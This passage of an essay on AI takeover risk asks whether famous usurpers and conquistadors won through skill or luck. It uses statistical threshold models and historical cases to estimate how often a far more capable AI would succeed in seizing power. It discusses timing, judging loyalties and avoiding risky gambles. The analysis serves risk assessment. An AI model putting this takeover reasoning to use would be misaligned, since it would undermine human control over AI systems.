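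Now suppose a historian knows someone's total but not how it divides. When the skill share is 50%, skill and luck are interchangeable, so the best guess is that half the total is skill. For normal scores in general, the best guess is the total multiplied by the covariance of S with the total and divided by the variance of the total. That covariance is 1, because L is independent of S, so the multiplier is just the skill share. The rule holds for every possible total, and therefore for the average over all winners:

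winners' average skill = skill share × winners' average total

The rest of the winners' average total is luck.

### One success in a thousand

If 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the threshold for success is 3.09 standard deviations above the average total. Most winners barely exceed it, so their average is only a little higher, at 3.37. With a skill share of 50%, one standard deviation of the total equals 1.41 standard deviations of skill, which puts the winners' average total 4.76 standard deviations of skill above the mean. Half of that, about 2.4, is skill, so the typical winner is more skilled than 99% of the people who try.

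Now a new actor arrives with exactly that much skill and ordinary luck, meaning a fresh draw from the same distribution as everyone else's. To reach 4.37 he needs about 2 from luck, which he gets 2.3% of the time. The same calculation for other skill shares gives these results:

| Skill share | Winners' average skill | Chance for a new actor with that skill | Skill needed for an even chance | Chance for an actor with a skill of 6 |
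|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.3% | 6.9 | 32% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.3% | 4.4 | 95% |
| 80% | 3.0 | 19% | 3.5 | nearly 100% |

A newcomer as able as the average winner is therefore still likely to fail. Even when skill accounts for 80% of the variance, he loses about four times in five. When skill accounts for 50%, he is 23 times as likely to win as the average person who tries, but this raises his chance only from 0.1% to about 2%.

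This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones because luck does not carry over. At a skill share of 50%, the winners were as far above average in luck as in skill. If all of them tried again, only about 5% would succeed. (That is higher than 2.3% because some winners are much abler than the average winner, and they raise the group's rate.)

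The last column is much better for the defender. On a bell curve, about one person in a billion has a skill of 6 or more. An actor at that level wins 95% of the time at a skill share of 50%, and about a third of the time even when luck has four times the variance of skill. A defender can accept that Caesar and Napoleon were very lucky, and that most equally able people would have lost, and still think an AI far more capable than either would probably win.

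That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that each extra unit of skill adds as much to the total as the one before. We can't use human records to test this assumption at a skill of 6. If skill beyond 4 adds nothing, the same AI wins 36% of the time at a skill share of 50% and 7% of the time at a skill share of 20%.

The results are very different when success is common. If half of all attempts succeed and the skill share is 50%, the winners' average skill is only 0.56, but a new actor with that skill succeeds 71% of the time. A rare success is better evidence of the winner's ability than a common one, but it is hard to repeat even for someone equally able.

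Nobody knows the skill share for seizures of power, and a low figure would be easy to misread because the share depends on how much the contenders differ in skill as well as on how much skill matters. *A normative theory of luck* (2023), a psychology paper, describes 1977 work by March and March on the careers of Wisconsin school superintendents. Their promotions and dismissals looked almost random, although the superintendents were presumably competent. The suggested explanation is that repeated selection had removed the weaker candidates and left people so similar in skill that luck decided between them.

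If usurpers differed little in skill, luck could have decided most of their contests even though a large difference in skill would have been decisive. A standard deviation of skill would then be a small amount of ability, and an AI could be many standard deviations above the average. This favours the defender, provided that the AI's opponents have not become equally capable with AI of their own.

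### When the most successful are not the ablest

In the threshold model, harder contests always have more skilled winners. This follows from the bell curve, and it can fail when luck works differently. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed how in their 2012 paper, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains their two models.

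In one model, simulated agents go through a series of trials in which each success makes the next more likely (the "Matthew effect"). Without this effect, the number of successes rises steadily with skill. When it is strong, the agents with the most successes are on average less skilled than those with somewhat fewer. The other model instead adds random noise to each agent's performance, and enough noise produces a similar result.

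Oikofuge explains the reversal by saying that moderately skilled agents so outnumber brilliant ones that the lucky among them dominate the top scores. This seems incomplete, because moderately skilled people are just as common in the threshold model, where the winners' average skill keeps rising as the threshold rises. *A normative theory of luck* mentions another factor, which is that the strength of the Matthew effect varies between agents by more than their skill does. The very highest scores therefore come mainly from agents whose situation magnified their early luck the most.

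Some data fit this pattern. *A normative theory of luck* reports Liu's analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. On average, artists with a top-20 hit reached no higher than the 40–45 range with their next single. Artists who had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single.

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the earnings of about 49,000 Swedish men with their scores on a cognitive test from military service. Average scores rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year (roughly €60,000), then levelled off and dipped slightly at the very top. The dip is small, so the safer reading is that very high earners are about as clever as fairly high earners. The men generally took the test before their careers, but as Oikofuge notes, the study leaves out motivation, social skills and creativity, which a usurper surely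 needs.

People find it hard to accept that the most successful performers may not be the most skilled, even when that is true of the performers they are judging. In an experiment described in a University of Warwick press release, 58% of observers still assumed that the most successful were the most skilled, even though they had clear feedback and an incentive to judge accurately.

But the reversal at the top does not always occur. Denrell and Liu showed in *The Outcome-Quality Dip* that when buyers care about popularity as well as quality, a product with a higher market share may have lower expected quality. *A normative theory of luck* applies the idea to ten simulated papers competing for citations, with the Matthew effect equally strong for all. If the effect is strong enough, quality dips among the moderately successful papers, but the most cited ones are again the best, because reaching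 the top takes both quality and an early lucky start.

That version probably doesn't fit the usurpers, because their situations were too unequal. Caesar inherited a political system in which a general could keep his legions for years, while Lenin had a small party and faced a collapsing government. If situations varied more than talent did, the most spectacular careers may indicate the most favourable situations.

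### Luck with a long tail

The most successful can be no abler than average even without large differences between situations. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms, each equally likely to have a skill of 1 or 0. A firm's performance was its skill plus a luck score that it drew once and kept. In every round, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%.

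With normally distributed luck, the proportion of skilled firms rose over time. With luck drawn from a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which produces enormous values far more often, the proportion rose at first but eventually fell back to almost 50%, where it had started. In that case, a firm that had survived 100 rounds was less likely to be skilled than one that had survived 20.

Distributions of this kind are called long-tailed. When luck is long-tailed and the bar is very high, a small head start makes almost no difference, because someone who needs 300 from luck is nearly as likely to get it as someone who needs 299. Denrell and colleagues proved that as the bar rises without limit, the proportion of skilled agents above it returns to their proportion in the whole population if and only if luck is long-tailed.

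Suppose again that 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and that each actor has a skill of 0 or 1. If luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about 97% of the winners have the higher skill. With the simulation's long-tailed luck, only 50.1% do, so winning reveals practically nothing about skill. With such luck, even being far more skilled than everyone else barely helps. An actor with a skill of 6, in a field where everyone else has 0 or 1, would succeed about 1.02 times in 1,000.

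Denrell and colleagues found the same rise and fall in simulations with many levels of skill but could not prove when it must happen. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper about errors in the rewards used to train AI systems, contains a theorem that covers many such cases. The theorem is about the sum of two independent quantities, which can be read here as skill and luck. If luck's tail is heavy enough and skill's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average skill of those above the bar returns to the population average as the bar keeps rising. But when Denrell and colleagues gave skill a long tail too, the survivors' average skill kept rising.

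Usurpers' luck may or may not be long-tailed. Denrell and colleagues contrast trading, where an unskilled person might make a fortune in a year, with the 100 metres, where someone who averages 15 seconds will never run under 10 by luck. Seizing power seems to fall between the two. Nobody wins a long war of conquest by accident, but according to Suetonius, a soldier found Claudius hiding behind a curtain after Caligula's murder and hailed him as emperor. The simulation also uses an extreme distribution, with a tail so heavy that it has no finite average.

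The result also requires luck to persist from round to round. When the firms drew new luck every round, the proportion of skilled ones always rose, even with long tails, because each round was a separate test of skill. By this standard, Napoleon's dozens of battles are better evidence of ability than Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor in a single afternoon. But Napoleon's battles were not fully separate tests, because an army that wins one battle usually enters the next one stronger.

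Finally, the proportion of skilled agents can fall only if the bar for survival rises as weaker competitors drop out. Denrell and colleagues found that it never falls when everyone above a fixed level survives. A usurper who must outlast a series of rivals faces a rising bar, but one who only has to overthrow a particular government may face a fixed one.

### Running the same contest eight times

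Historians can't rerun the Roman civil war to see how often Caesar would win, but sociologists have done something similar with pop songs. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an online music market, often called the Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

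Some participants chose songs without knowing what others had chosen, and a song's popularity in this group served as the measure of its quality. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds". These participants could see how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song, and every count started at zero. The eight worlds were thus eight histories with the same songs, the same starting point and the same kind of audience.

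Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal. Popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose independently. Success also became harder to predict, because the same song did better in some worlds than in others. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which showed the songs in order of popularity instead of in a random grid.

Quality did matter on average. Salganik and colleagues write that the best songs "never do very badly", the worst never do extremely well, and almost any other result is possible. The best songs had the least predictable market shares, since they had the most to gain from a lucky start.

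Anyone who saw only one of these worlds would probably find its winning song easy to explain. The song would be good, since bad songs did not become great hits, and its admirers could point to its merits. They would not see the worlds in which the same song finished well down the list. Salganik and colleagues suggest that experts fail to predict hits because hits are predictable only up to a limit, however much skill or information the expert has.

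In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the experimenters inverted the ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so the false ranking did not hold for the market as a whole. This fits the threshold model rather well, because a song had to be much better than the rest, not just fairly good, to have much protection from a bad start.

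Politics resembles this market in an important way, because people often support whoever they expect to win. But there are large differences. Downloading a song carries almost no risk, while people who back the wrong usurper can be killed, so early impressions may matter more in politics, or people may be more careful about trusting them. Unlike a song, a usurper can also respond to a poor start. Lenin could go into exile, wait and try again, so skill could offset bad luck in a way that the experiment left out.

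### Boldness among the winners

A list of winners will also contain an unusual number of people who took great risks. *A normative theory of luck* explains this with a model that James March, an organisation theorist, published in 1991. In the model, many firms compete for first place, and they differ in how well they perform on average and how much their performance varies. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm with the most variable performance, whatever its average.

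The threshold model shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose the bar stays at 4.37 and a bold actor chooses a plan that doubles the standard deviation of his luck from 1 to 2. If his skill is 2.4, his chance of success rises from 2.3% to 16%. A cautious actor would need about one more standard deviation of skill to do as well. A bold actor of average skill has a 1.4% chance, compared with less than 1 in 100,000 for a cautious one. The bold plan also makes terrible results more likely, but the actors who suffer them do not appear on the list of successes.

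Caesar is supposed to have compared his march into Italy to a throw of the dice. When such a gamble succeeds, some of what looks like superior judgment or ability in the usurper may be a willingness to accept odds that most equally able people would refuse.

Traits other than ambition also affect who tries to seize power. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that people willing to seize power are more likely than others to have what psychologists call "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness). The essay is about how such people would rule rather than how often they succeed.

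Boldness most helps an actor who would otherwise expect to lose. For an actor with a skill of 6, well above the bar of 4.37, the bold plan lowers the chance of success from 95% to 79%. An AI that strong would do better to avoid the gambles that made many usurpers famous.

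## What counts as luck in a seizure of power

The threshold model treats luck as a single number covering everything except skill. This is enough for the arithmetic, but anyone defending the upper-tail reply also needs to know how much of the luck a more capable actor could have done without, which depends on what the luck consisted of.

### Chance, circumstance and ignorance

Some luck is pure chance, such as a stray bullet or a sudden storm. In 1796, Napoleon Bonaparte led a charge at the bridge of Arcole, and Austrian fire killed an aide beside him. However skilled he was, he could not have predicted where the next shot would land. But an able commander can reduce this kind of risk by leading from further back or by winning with fewer battles. Napoleon fought roughly sixty battles. If each carried a 2% risk of death (an invented figure), he had about a 30% chance of surviving them all.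 Halving the risk per battle raises this to about 55%.

Other luck lies in the circumstances, such as a collapsing state or a command already held. Marx wrote in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852) that people make their own history, but not in circumstances they have chosen. The French Revolution opened high commands to men who could never have reached them before. In an 1898 essay on the individual's role in history, the Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov pointed out that in 1789 several of Napoleon's future marshals were sergeants or corporals, one was a dyer and another taught fencing. He thought Napoleon himself would have died a little-known general or colonel if the old monarchy had lasted another 75 years. Even an able actor has to find good circumstances, wait for them or make them, and making them usually takes power that the actor already has.

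Part of luck is ignorance of things the actor could in principle have known. In 1836, Napoleon's nephew Louis-Napoleon tried to start a rising in Strasbourg. An artillery regiment joined him, but the infantry at the next barracks arrested him. Someone who knew the infantry's mood would have tried elsewhere or not at all. Better information can therefore greatly reduce this part of luck, but it probably can't eliminate it. Asking soldiers about their loyalties may give the plot away, and some soldiers have no decision to reveal until they see what the others are doing.

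Whether something counts as chance or ignorance depends on the ability of whoever is trying to predict it. Nobody in 1588 could have forecast the storms that wrecked the Spanish Armada, but a modern meteorologist would have seen them coming. Some of what was chance for Caesar might likewise be ignorance for an AI, which it might be able to remedy. How much it could remedy depends on how predictable people are. If the usurpers' luck was mostly ignorance, the threshold model understates the chances of an actor with much better information. If it was mostly circumstance, better information would mainly help the actor recognize when not to try.

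### Machiavelli on ability and fortune

Niccolò Machiavelli, a Florentine diplomat, drew a similar distinction between ability and fortune in 1513. In chapter 6 of *The Prince*, he says that the greatest founders of states, among them Moses, Cyrus and Romulus, owed fortune only their opportunity. That opportunity was usually other people's misfortune. Moses needed the Israelites to be slaves in Egypt, and Cyrus needed the Persians to resent the Medes and the Medes to have grown soft after a long peace. Machiavelli writes that ability and opportunity would each have been wasted without the other.

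In the same chapter, Machiavelli advises new rulers to imitate the greatest founders, as an archer aims above a distant target so that the arrow will reach it. This is an early form of the upper-tail reply, because it takes the most capable founders as the standard for a newcomer. But Machiavelli doesn't estimate how often imitators succeed, and his advice could be sound even if most of them fail. The great founders he cites also all succeeded, and some of them are figures of legend.

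Machiavelli does discuss one loser, Girolamo Savonarola, a friar who dominated Florence in the 1490s and fell when the crowd stopped believing in him. He concludes that armed prophets have always conquered and unarmed ones have come to ruin. Comparing losers with winners is the right method, but the rule is too strong. Simon bar Kokhba, whom many Jews took for the messiah, had a large army and lost to Rome in the year 135. The rule also gives little support to the argument that skill explains success, because the winners differ from Savonarola in having weapons.

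Chapter 7 of *The Prince* is largely about Cesare Borgia, whom Machiavelli knew and admired. Borgia owed his start to circumstance, since his father was Pope Alexander VI. Alexander helped the French king into Italy, partly to upset the balance among the states that stood in his son's way. He created an opportunity for his son, and being pope put him in a position to do so. Borgia used his start well, breaking the rival noble families, winning over their followers and preparing for the possibility that a hostile pope would succeed his father.

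But when Alexander died in August 1503, Borgia was dangerously ill himself. He told Machiavelli that he had planned for everything that might happen at his father's death, except that he would be close to death too. The two men had fallen ill within days of each other, probably with the same fever, which makes the coincidence less remarkable. Someone who prepares for two misfortunes separately can still be unprepared when a common cause brings both at once.

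Machiavelli at first blames Borgia's fall on the extreme malice of fortune, but he ends the chapter by saying that Borgia ruined himself by letting a cardinal he had wronged become Pope Julius II. Even Machiavelli, who had talked to Borgia at the time, could not quite settle whether chance or bad judgment was responsible. The story shows that great ability does not guarantee success, which few defenders would deny.

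In chapter 25, Machiavelli says that fortune decides about half of our actions and leaves us the other half, "or perhaps a little less". He was describing how far people control their affairs in general, and he gives no evidence for the figure, so it doesn't show that skill accounts for about 50% of the outcome when someone tries to seize power. He also compares fortune to a river that floods the plain unless people have built embankments in dry weather, which is another argument for hedging.

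Machiavelli also argues in this chapter that success depends on whether a man's temperament suits the times. Julius II acted impetuously all his life and always succeeded because the times suited him. Machiavelli thinks a period calling for caution would have ruined him, since he could not have changed his ways. In the threshold model, skill adds the same amount whatever the luck, whereas here the same trait can help or hurt depending on the times. This gives a defender some support, because Machiavelli says that a man who changed his conduct with the times would keep his good fortune, and an AI might well change its manner more easily than Julius could. If chapter 6 is right, though, it would still need an opportunity.

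### Malaparte and Trotsky

Curzio Malaparte, an Italian journalist, argued in *Technique of the Coup d'État* (1931) that a small, trained team could seize a modern state whatever the condition of the country. His main example in the opening chapter, which appears in abridged form as *The Bolshevik Coup d'Etat and Trotsky's Tactics of Insurrection, 1917*, is the October Revolution. In his telling, most of the Bolshevik leaders wanted a mass uprising, while Leon Trotsky relied on about a thousand men who targeted Petrograd's technical services instead of its ministries. Malaparte has Trotsky declare that an insurrection needs no favourable circumstances. Malaparte also writes that Alexander Kerensky, the head of the Russian government, did everything a British or French prime minister would have done in his place.

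Malaparte's own account counts against the idea that a sufficiently skilled team can ignore circumstances, an idea that would suit people who expect an AI takeover to be easy. The circumstances he describes are extremely favorable. His Petrograd has some 200,000 deserters in it, and the team goes unnoticed because the streets and offices are in chaos. His Trotsky says this chaos is more useful than a general strike, and delays the attack on the government's last refuge until he is sure the garrison will not come to its rescue.

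Malaparte's Polish examples do not help him much either. Tikhanov Library's *Wolfgang Kapp*, an extract from the same book, describes Warsaw in 1920, when nobody attempted a coup even though the Red Army was close to the city and the government was weak. This suggests that good circumstances are not enough, but not that they are unnecessary. In another extract, Tikhanov Library's *Józef Piłsudski*, Malaparte calls Piłsudski incapable of planning a coup according to the rules of the art. Piłsudski nevertheless took power in 1926, so mastery of the rules seems unnecessary.

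A proper test of Malaparte's theory would need an organised team in a country that was not collapsing. An attempted coup in Estonia came close to this in December 1924, when about 300 communists tried to take the capital by surprise. Most of the soldiers stayed loyal, the workers did not join in, and the government crushed the rising within hours. Malaparte could reply that the team was not good enough, but if the only way to judge a team is by whether it won, no failure could count against the theory.

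Trotsky (1932), by then in exile, rejected Malaparte's account in *In Defence Of October*, a speech to social democratic students in Copenhagen. He said that Malaparte had invented conversations between Trotsky and Lenin, and asked why successful revolutions are so rare if a few technical recipes are enough. This is a fair argument from the base rate, although revolutions might also be rare because few people had tried the recipes.

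Trotsky listed what the October Revolution had required: a decaying ruling class, a middle class with no popular following, peasants who wanted land, oppressed nationalities and heavily burdened workers. The failed revolution of 1905 had served as a rehearsal, and the world war had made every conflict worse. He thought these conditions were enough to start a revolution, but that winning it also required the Bolshevik party. He compared the party to an obstetrician performing a Caesarean, who is skilled and perhaps indispensable but did not cause the pregnancy.

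In "The Art of Insurrection", a chapter of *The History of the Russian Revolution*, Trotsky identifies a logical error made by the French conspirator Auguste Blanqui. Blanqui had seen many risings fail through bad tactics, and inferred that good tactics would guarantee victory. People make a similar mistake when they infer from the ability of the winners that able people usually win.

In the same chapter, Trotsky writes that winning over the troops was the hardest task to calculate in advance. Most of the Petrograd garrison had already changed sides before the fighting started, which he attributes to "a happy combination of circumstances". The Bolsheviks therefore knew beforehand much of what Louis-Napoleon had to guess in Strasbourg.

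Trotsky was not a neutral witness, because as a Marxist he wanted October to be the work of history and the masses rather than of a clever conspiracy. He also says that all the necessary conditions had come together only once, so his list of them rests on a single success, and almost any striking feature of Russia in 1917 could have been on it. He does compare Russia with failures elsewhere, such as the Paris Commune and the German revolution of 1918, and blames them mainly on the lack of a good enough party. But he seems to repeat Malaparte's error by judging the quality of those parties largely by their results.

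Trotsky still has the much stronger argument. Malaparte claimed that circumstances do not matter at all, so Trotsky can refute him with a single circumstance without which the rising would have failed, and the garrison's attitude is very plausibly one. Trotsky does not show that circumstances made a Bolshevik victory certain, and his own evidence suggests they did not. He quotes an organiser from a rival party who believed that one or two loyal, capable regiments could have kept the whole garrison obedient. If the margin was that small, good organisation may well have decided the outcome.

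### Finding an opportunity and having one

Trotsky thought that the leaders' most important task was to choose the moment for a rising, which would have a chance of success only during a period of weeks, or at most a few months. Lenin decided in September 1917 that the time had come. Zinoviev and Kamenev, both longtime Bolshevik leaders with much the same information, counted the government's forces and advised against it. Since experienced people disagreed, recognising the opportunity evidently took judgment. Lenin deserves credit for that, although one correct call may also be a lucky guess.

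Lenin deserves much less credit for the opportunity itself. In January 1917, while in exile in Zurich, he told an audience of young socialists that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The Tsar fell less than two months later.

Recognizing who would support him can improve a plotter's chances only so far, as an invented example shows. A plotter needs the support of one regiment out of four, and can approach only one before the authorities find out. Half the time, exactly one of the four would join him, and otherwise none would. If he guesses, he succeeds 12.5% of the time. If he can judge the regiments' loyalties perfectly and holds back when none would join, he succeeds 50% of the time. He also succeeds in every attempt he makes, so a historian who looked only at attempts would think him unstoppable. But half the time, however perceptive he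 is, he can succeed only by waiting for loyalties to change (an AI might be better at waiting than a mortal plotter) or by changing them himself.

Skill and circumstance are hardest to separate when a usurper changes the circumstances himself. Links' *Leon Trotsky and revolutionary insurrection* quotes an early statement by Stalin, later Trotsky's enemy, that the party owed the garrison's rapid change of sides above all to Trotsky. Trotsky himself gave the credit to circumstances.

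One useful comparison keeps the person and changes the situation. Trotsky had also been a leader of the workers' council in the same city in 1905, but that time most of the army stayed loyal to the Tsar, and the police arrested him. He had no doubt learned something by 1917, but three years of disastrous war probably made more difference to the soldiers. Trotsky looks more important if we keep the situation and change the person, since few of his colleagues could move a crowd of soldiers as he could. An opportunity that someone helped create is therefore partly due to skill, to the extent that other people in the same position would not have created it.

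### Why biographies credit the winner

Biographies seldom make either comparison. A biographer follows one person through one set of events, so the person's decisions look like causes and the circumstances look like background. Recognising an opening and having one then seem like a single achievement. Tony Cliff, in his life of Trotsky, calls him the greatest artist of insurrection. That may be a fair description of how Trotsky used the situation in Petrograd, but a reader can easily take it as an explanation of why that situation arose.

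Plekhanov described a related "optical illusion", in which we credit a leader personally with power that came from public demand. By 1799 many people in France wanted a general to restore order, and the politician Sieyès was looking for what he called a good sword. His first choice, Joubert, died in battle at Novi (Plekhanov confuses him with another general, Jourdan). People then mentioned Moreau, MacDonald and Bernadotte, and only later Bonaparte. Bonaparte's power looks unique because, once he had the position, his rivals could not show what they would have done with it.

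Plekhanov probably underrates how much the choice of general mattered. He concedes that a more peaceful man might not have roused all of Europe against him, in which case the Bourbon kings would not have returned. But his point about the vacancy is good, and it affects the odds. If one of five equally suitable generals was certain to seize power, each had only a 20% chance of being the one who did. A biographer who writes only about the winner can easily make his rise seem nearly inevitable.

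Hostile writers, like admirers, can give a usurper too much credit for his success. Louis-Napoleon, who had earlier plotted at Strasbourg, overthrew the French republic in December 1851, and Victor Hugo attacked him for it in a furious book. In an 1869 preface, Marx complained that Hugo had made Louis-Napoleon great instead of little by crediting him with a power of initiative "unparalleled in world history". Marx himself thought class conflict in France had allowed a "grotesque mediocrity" to play the hero.

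Louis-Napoleon's career is unusually informative because he tried to seize power three times. He failed at Strasbourg in 1836 and again at Boulogne in 1840, when he landed with a few dozen followers and the garrison refused to join him. He succeeded in 1851 and then held power for almost nineteen years, which suggests he had some ability. He may have become abler between the ages of 32 and 43, but his position had changed more. By 1851 he was already president of France, and he had chosen the generals himself.

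## Whether skill explains the Spanish and Portuguese conquests

People who study AI risk have debated Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso more closely than any other usurpers, so these three are a good test of the premise that the famous usurpers won through skill.

### Three conquerors from one region

Kokotajlo accepts that some of history's conquerors may simply have been very skilled, very lucky or both, but rejects the idea that three from Spain and Portugal could have succeeded by coincidence between about 1506 and 1533. As a rough calculation, suppose the region produced a commander capable of such a conquest once a century on average (an invented figure), each independently of the others. The chance of three or more such commanders in a given 30 years would then be about 0.4%. The result is the same if each conquest instead needed a stroke of luck that came once a century. Three conquests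 so close together would be unsurprising if many Spaniards and Portuguese shared an advantage.

The real coincidence would be less extreme than this. Kokotajlo started from two men who were already famous, and someone searching a hundred regions and periods would have about a 30% chance of finding such a cluster somewhere. The conquests also weren't independent, since Pizarro consulted Cortés before setting out for Peru. Still, the argument counts against the idea that each man got lucky separately.

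The clustering of the three conquests counts as much against rare genius as it does against luck. Kokotajlo draws the same conclusion, writing that the explanation "can't just be that they were all exceptional commanders". In the discussion under his post, he added that he had picked three cases so close together because neither luck nor genius seemed able to explain them. This is a problem for the upper-tail reply, which needs the winners to be people of extreme ability. Its defenders can't easily use the clustering to dismiss luck while also presenting the three men as examples of genius.

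The cluster also doesn't rule out lucky timing. All three men sailed within a few decades of the first voyages that made such conquests possible. Shared circumstances explain a cluster as well as shared skill does, because if any competent captain of that generation would have met opponents who were unprepared for him, we should expect several successes close together.

### Equipment and experience

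Kokotajlo credits the conquerors' cunning as well as their technology. To show that technology wasn't enough, he imagines Cortés giving his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them until they had mastered it, and then leaving. He doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He says they might have succeeded under an exceptional commander.

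This thought experiment changes more than who holds the weapons. The 500 warriors would have had old enemies nearby, no resistance to smallpox and no king across the sea. Kokotajlo points out elsewhere that all three conquerors gained from claiming to represent a powerful state that would soon send more men. Cortés was lying, since the men on their way had come to arrest him. If the 500 failed, it might be because they couldn't make this claim. The remark about an exceptional commander also makes individual talent part of the explanation again, at least as a substitute for whatever else the locals lacked.

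Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' cunning came from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent most of a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. The Incas had heard nothing about the fall of the Aztecs. They let Pizarro pass their defences, their emperor came to meet him with unarmed attendants, and they went on obeying the emperor after Pizarro had captured him.

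Kokotajlo compares them with the Japanese who faced American warships in 1853, and whose technological disadvantage he thinks was at least as large. Dutch traders had warned the Japanese government that Commodore Perry was coming, and the man in charge stayed well away from him. Japan kept its independence and modernised. Kokotajlo puts only modest weight on this example, because Japan may also have been more united and the Americans less greedy.

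Experience counts as skill because a captain carries it into his next attempt. But hundreds of Spaniards in the Caribbean were experienced too, so Cortés's experience doesn't show that he belonged to a tiny elite.

The evidence that the conquerors were especially cunning is mixed. According to HistoryNet, Cortés drew the wrong lessons from beating a Maya army of mostly conscripted commoners. He underestimated the Aztecs, who had avoided battle on their ruler's orders, and overestimated his Totonac allies. A small party of Tlaxcalans surprised him by fighting back, killing two of his horses and wounding three more. In 1520, while Cortés was away from the Aztec capital, his lieutenant Pedro de Alvarado massacred nobles at a festival and provoked the uprising that drove the Spaniards out. Kokotajlo later checked his forecasts against a history of the conquest and found that the Aztecs had gathered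 far better intelligence about Cortés than he had forecast. He could not decide whether they had really been worse at diplomacy than the Spaniards.

### Smallpox and civil war

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected under the original post that Kokotajlo had missed the main cause. He read historians as saying that Old World diseases brought down the American empires, and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett also noted that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. That comparison is hard to interpret, because Africans could resist European diseases but Europeans had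 little resistance to malaria.

Much of the exchange was about the effect of losing 90% of the population. Kokotajlo argued that the Spaniards would still have been outnumbered by a thousand to one instead of ten thousand to one, so a small force would still have beaten enormous odds. Barnett replied that when nine people in ten die, a civilisation more or less stops existing, because nobody is left to hold the chain of command together. As another commenter pointed out, Kokotajlo was assuming that losing 90% of the people meant losing about 90% of the power, while Barnett was assuming something more like 99.9%.

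Mexico lost 90% of its population over "less than a century", according to The New York Review of Books, but Kokotajlo came to think that the loss at the time of the conquests was nearer to half. He compared this to the Black Death, which as far as he knew had not allowed small bands of outsiders to take over European kingdoms, though he hadn't looked into it.

For Mexico, the order of events is more informative than the death toll. Cortés had allied with the city-state of Tlaxcala and taken the emperor hostage before smallpox arrived in 1520, but he had also lost the capital before the epidemic reached it. While he prepared to return, smallpox killed the emperor's successor and many of the people who would have defended the city. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* describes the Aztecs as unable to defend themselves after the epidemic. That seems exaggerated, since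 they held out under siege for more than two months.

Kokotajlo at first qualified his conclusion by adding the words "In times of chaos & disruption, at least". After reading several histories, he withdrew the addition and said his original claims had been correct. His detailed findings were more cautious. He put Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox at definitely more than 10% and possibly more than 50%. If it was 20%, smallpox could have been the most important single cause of the victory, even though Cortés might have won without it. Kokotajlo agreed that disease had started the civil war in Peru, but thought a civil war with any other cause would have helped Pizarro just as much.

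Kokotajlo's findings on Mexico and Peru came mainly from the histories that William Prescott published in the 1840s. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviewed eight recent books by historians, most of whom have moved away from Prescott's picture of brave and resourceful Europeans as the main actors. Kokotajlo argued against the importance of disease partly on the grounds that Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months before it came. That story is based largely on Cortés's own letters. In a 2018 review of Matthew Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Marshall Eakin reports that Restall, a historian, calls the emperor's supposed surrender "one of human history's great lies". However, the alliance with Tlaxcala did come before the epidemic, so part of Kokotajlo's argument still holds.

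### How wide the military gap was

A reader of the conquistador post later quoted Bret Devereaux, a military historian who thinks the technological advantage was enormous. In *Teaching Paradox, Europa Universalis IV, Part IV* (2021), an essay on his blog, ACOUP, about a strategy game, Devereaux calls the conquest of the Americas "wildly overdetermined". He means that any one of several causes would have given almost any complex farming society from the Old World an advantage likely to prove overwhelming. His list includes disease, steel, horses, ocean-going ships and disciplined formations. Apart from the ships, the technologies were so old that a Roman legion or Han Chinese army from some fifteen centuries earlier would have had many of the same advantages, if it could have crossed the ocean.

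If Devereaux is right, the first Old World army to arrive would probably have won under any competent general. But he is explaining why one hemisphere was likely to conquer the other. That leaves open how a few hundred Spaniards, far fewer than the roughly 5,000 men in a Roman legion, started the process and brought down an empire within about two years.

The gap may also have been narrower in practice. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo said that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. R. Alan Covey's history of the conquest of Peru, one of the books Dyck reviews, gives examples of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. After his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses first among the important technologies and guns near the bottom. He was surprised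 to find that a small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around the Aztec capital had been extremely important and perhaps necessary.

Afonso had no epidemic to help him, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. Devereaux attributes Portuguese control of trade in the Indian Ocean to warships that no other ships in the region could beat. J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* (2018) that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-European states. These accounts are compatible, because the Portuguese could dominate the sea while avoiding conflict with the great land empires. Afonso showed good judgment, though not obviously genius, in choosing goals that ships could achieve.

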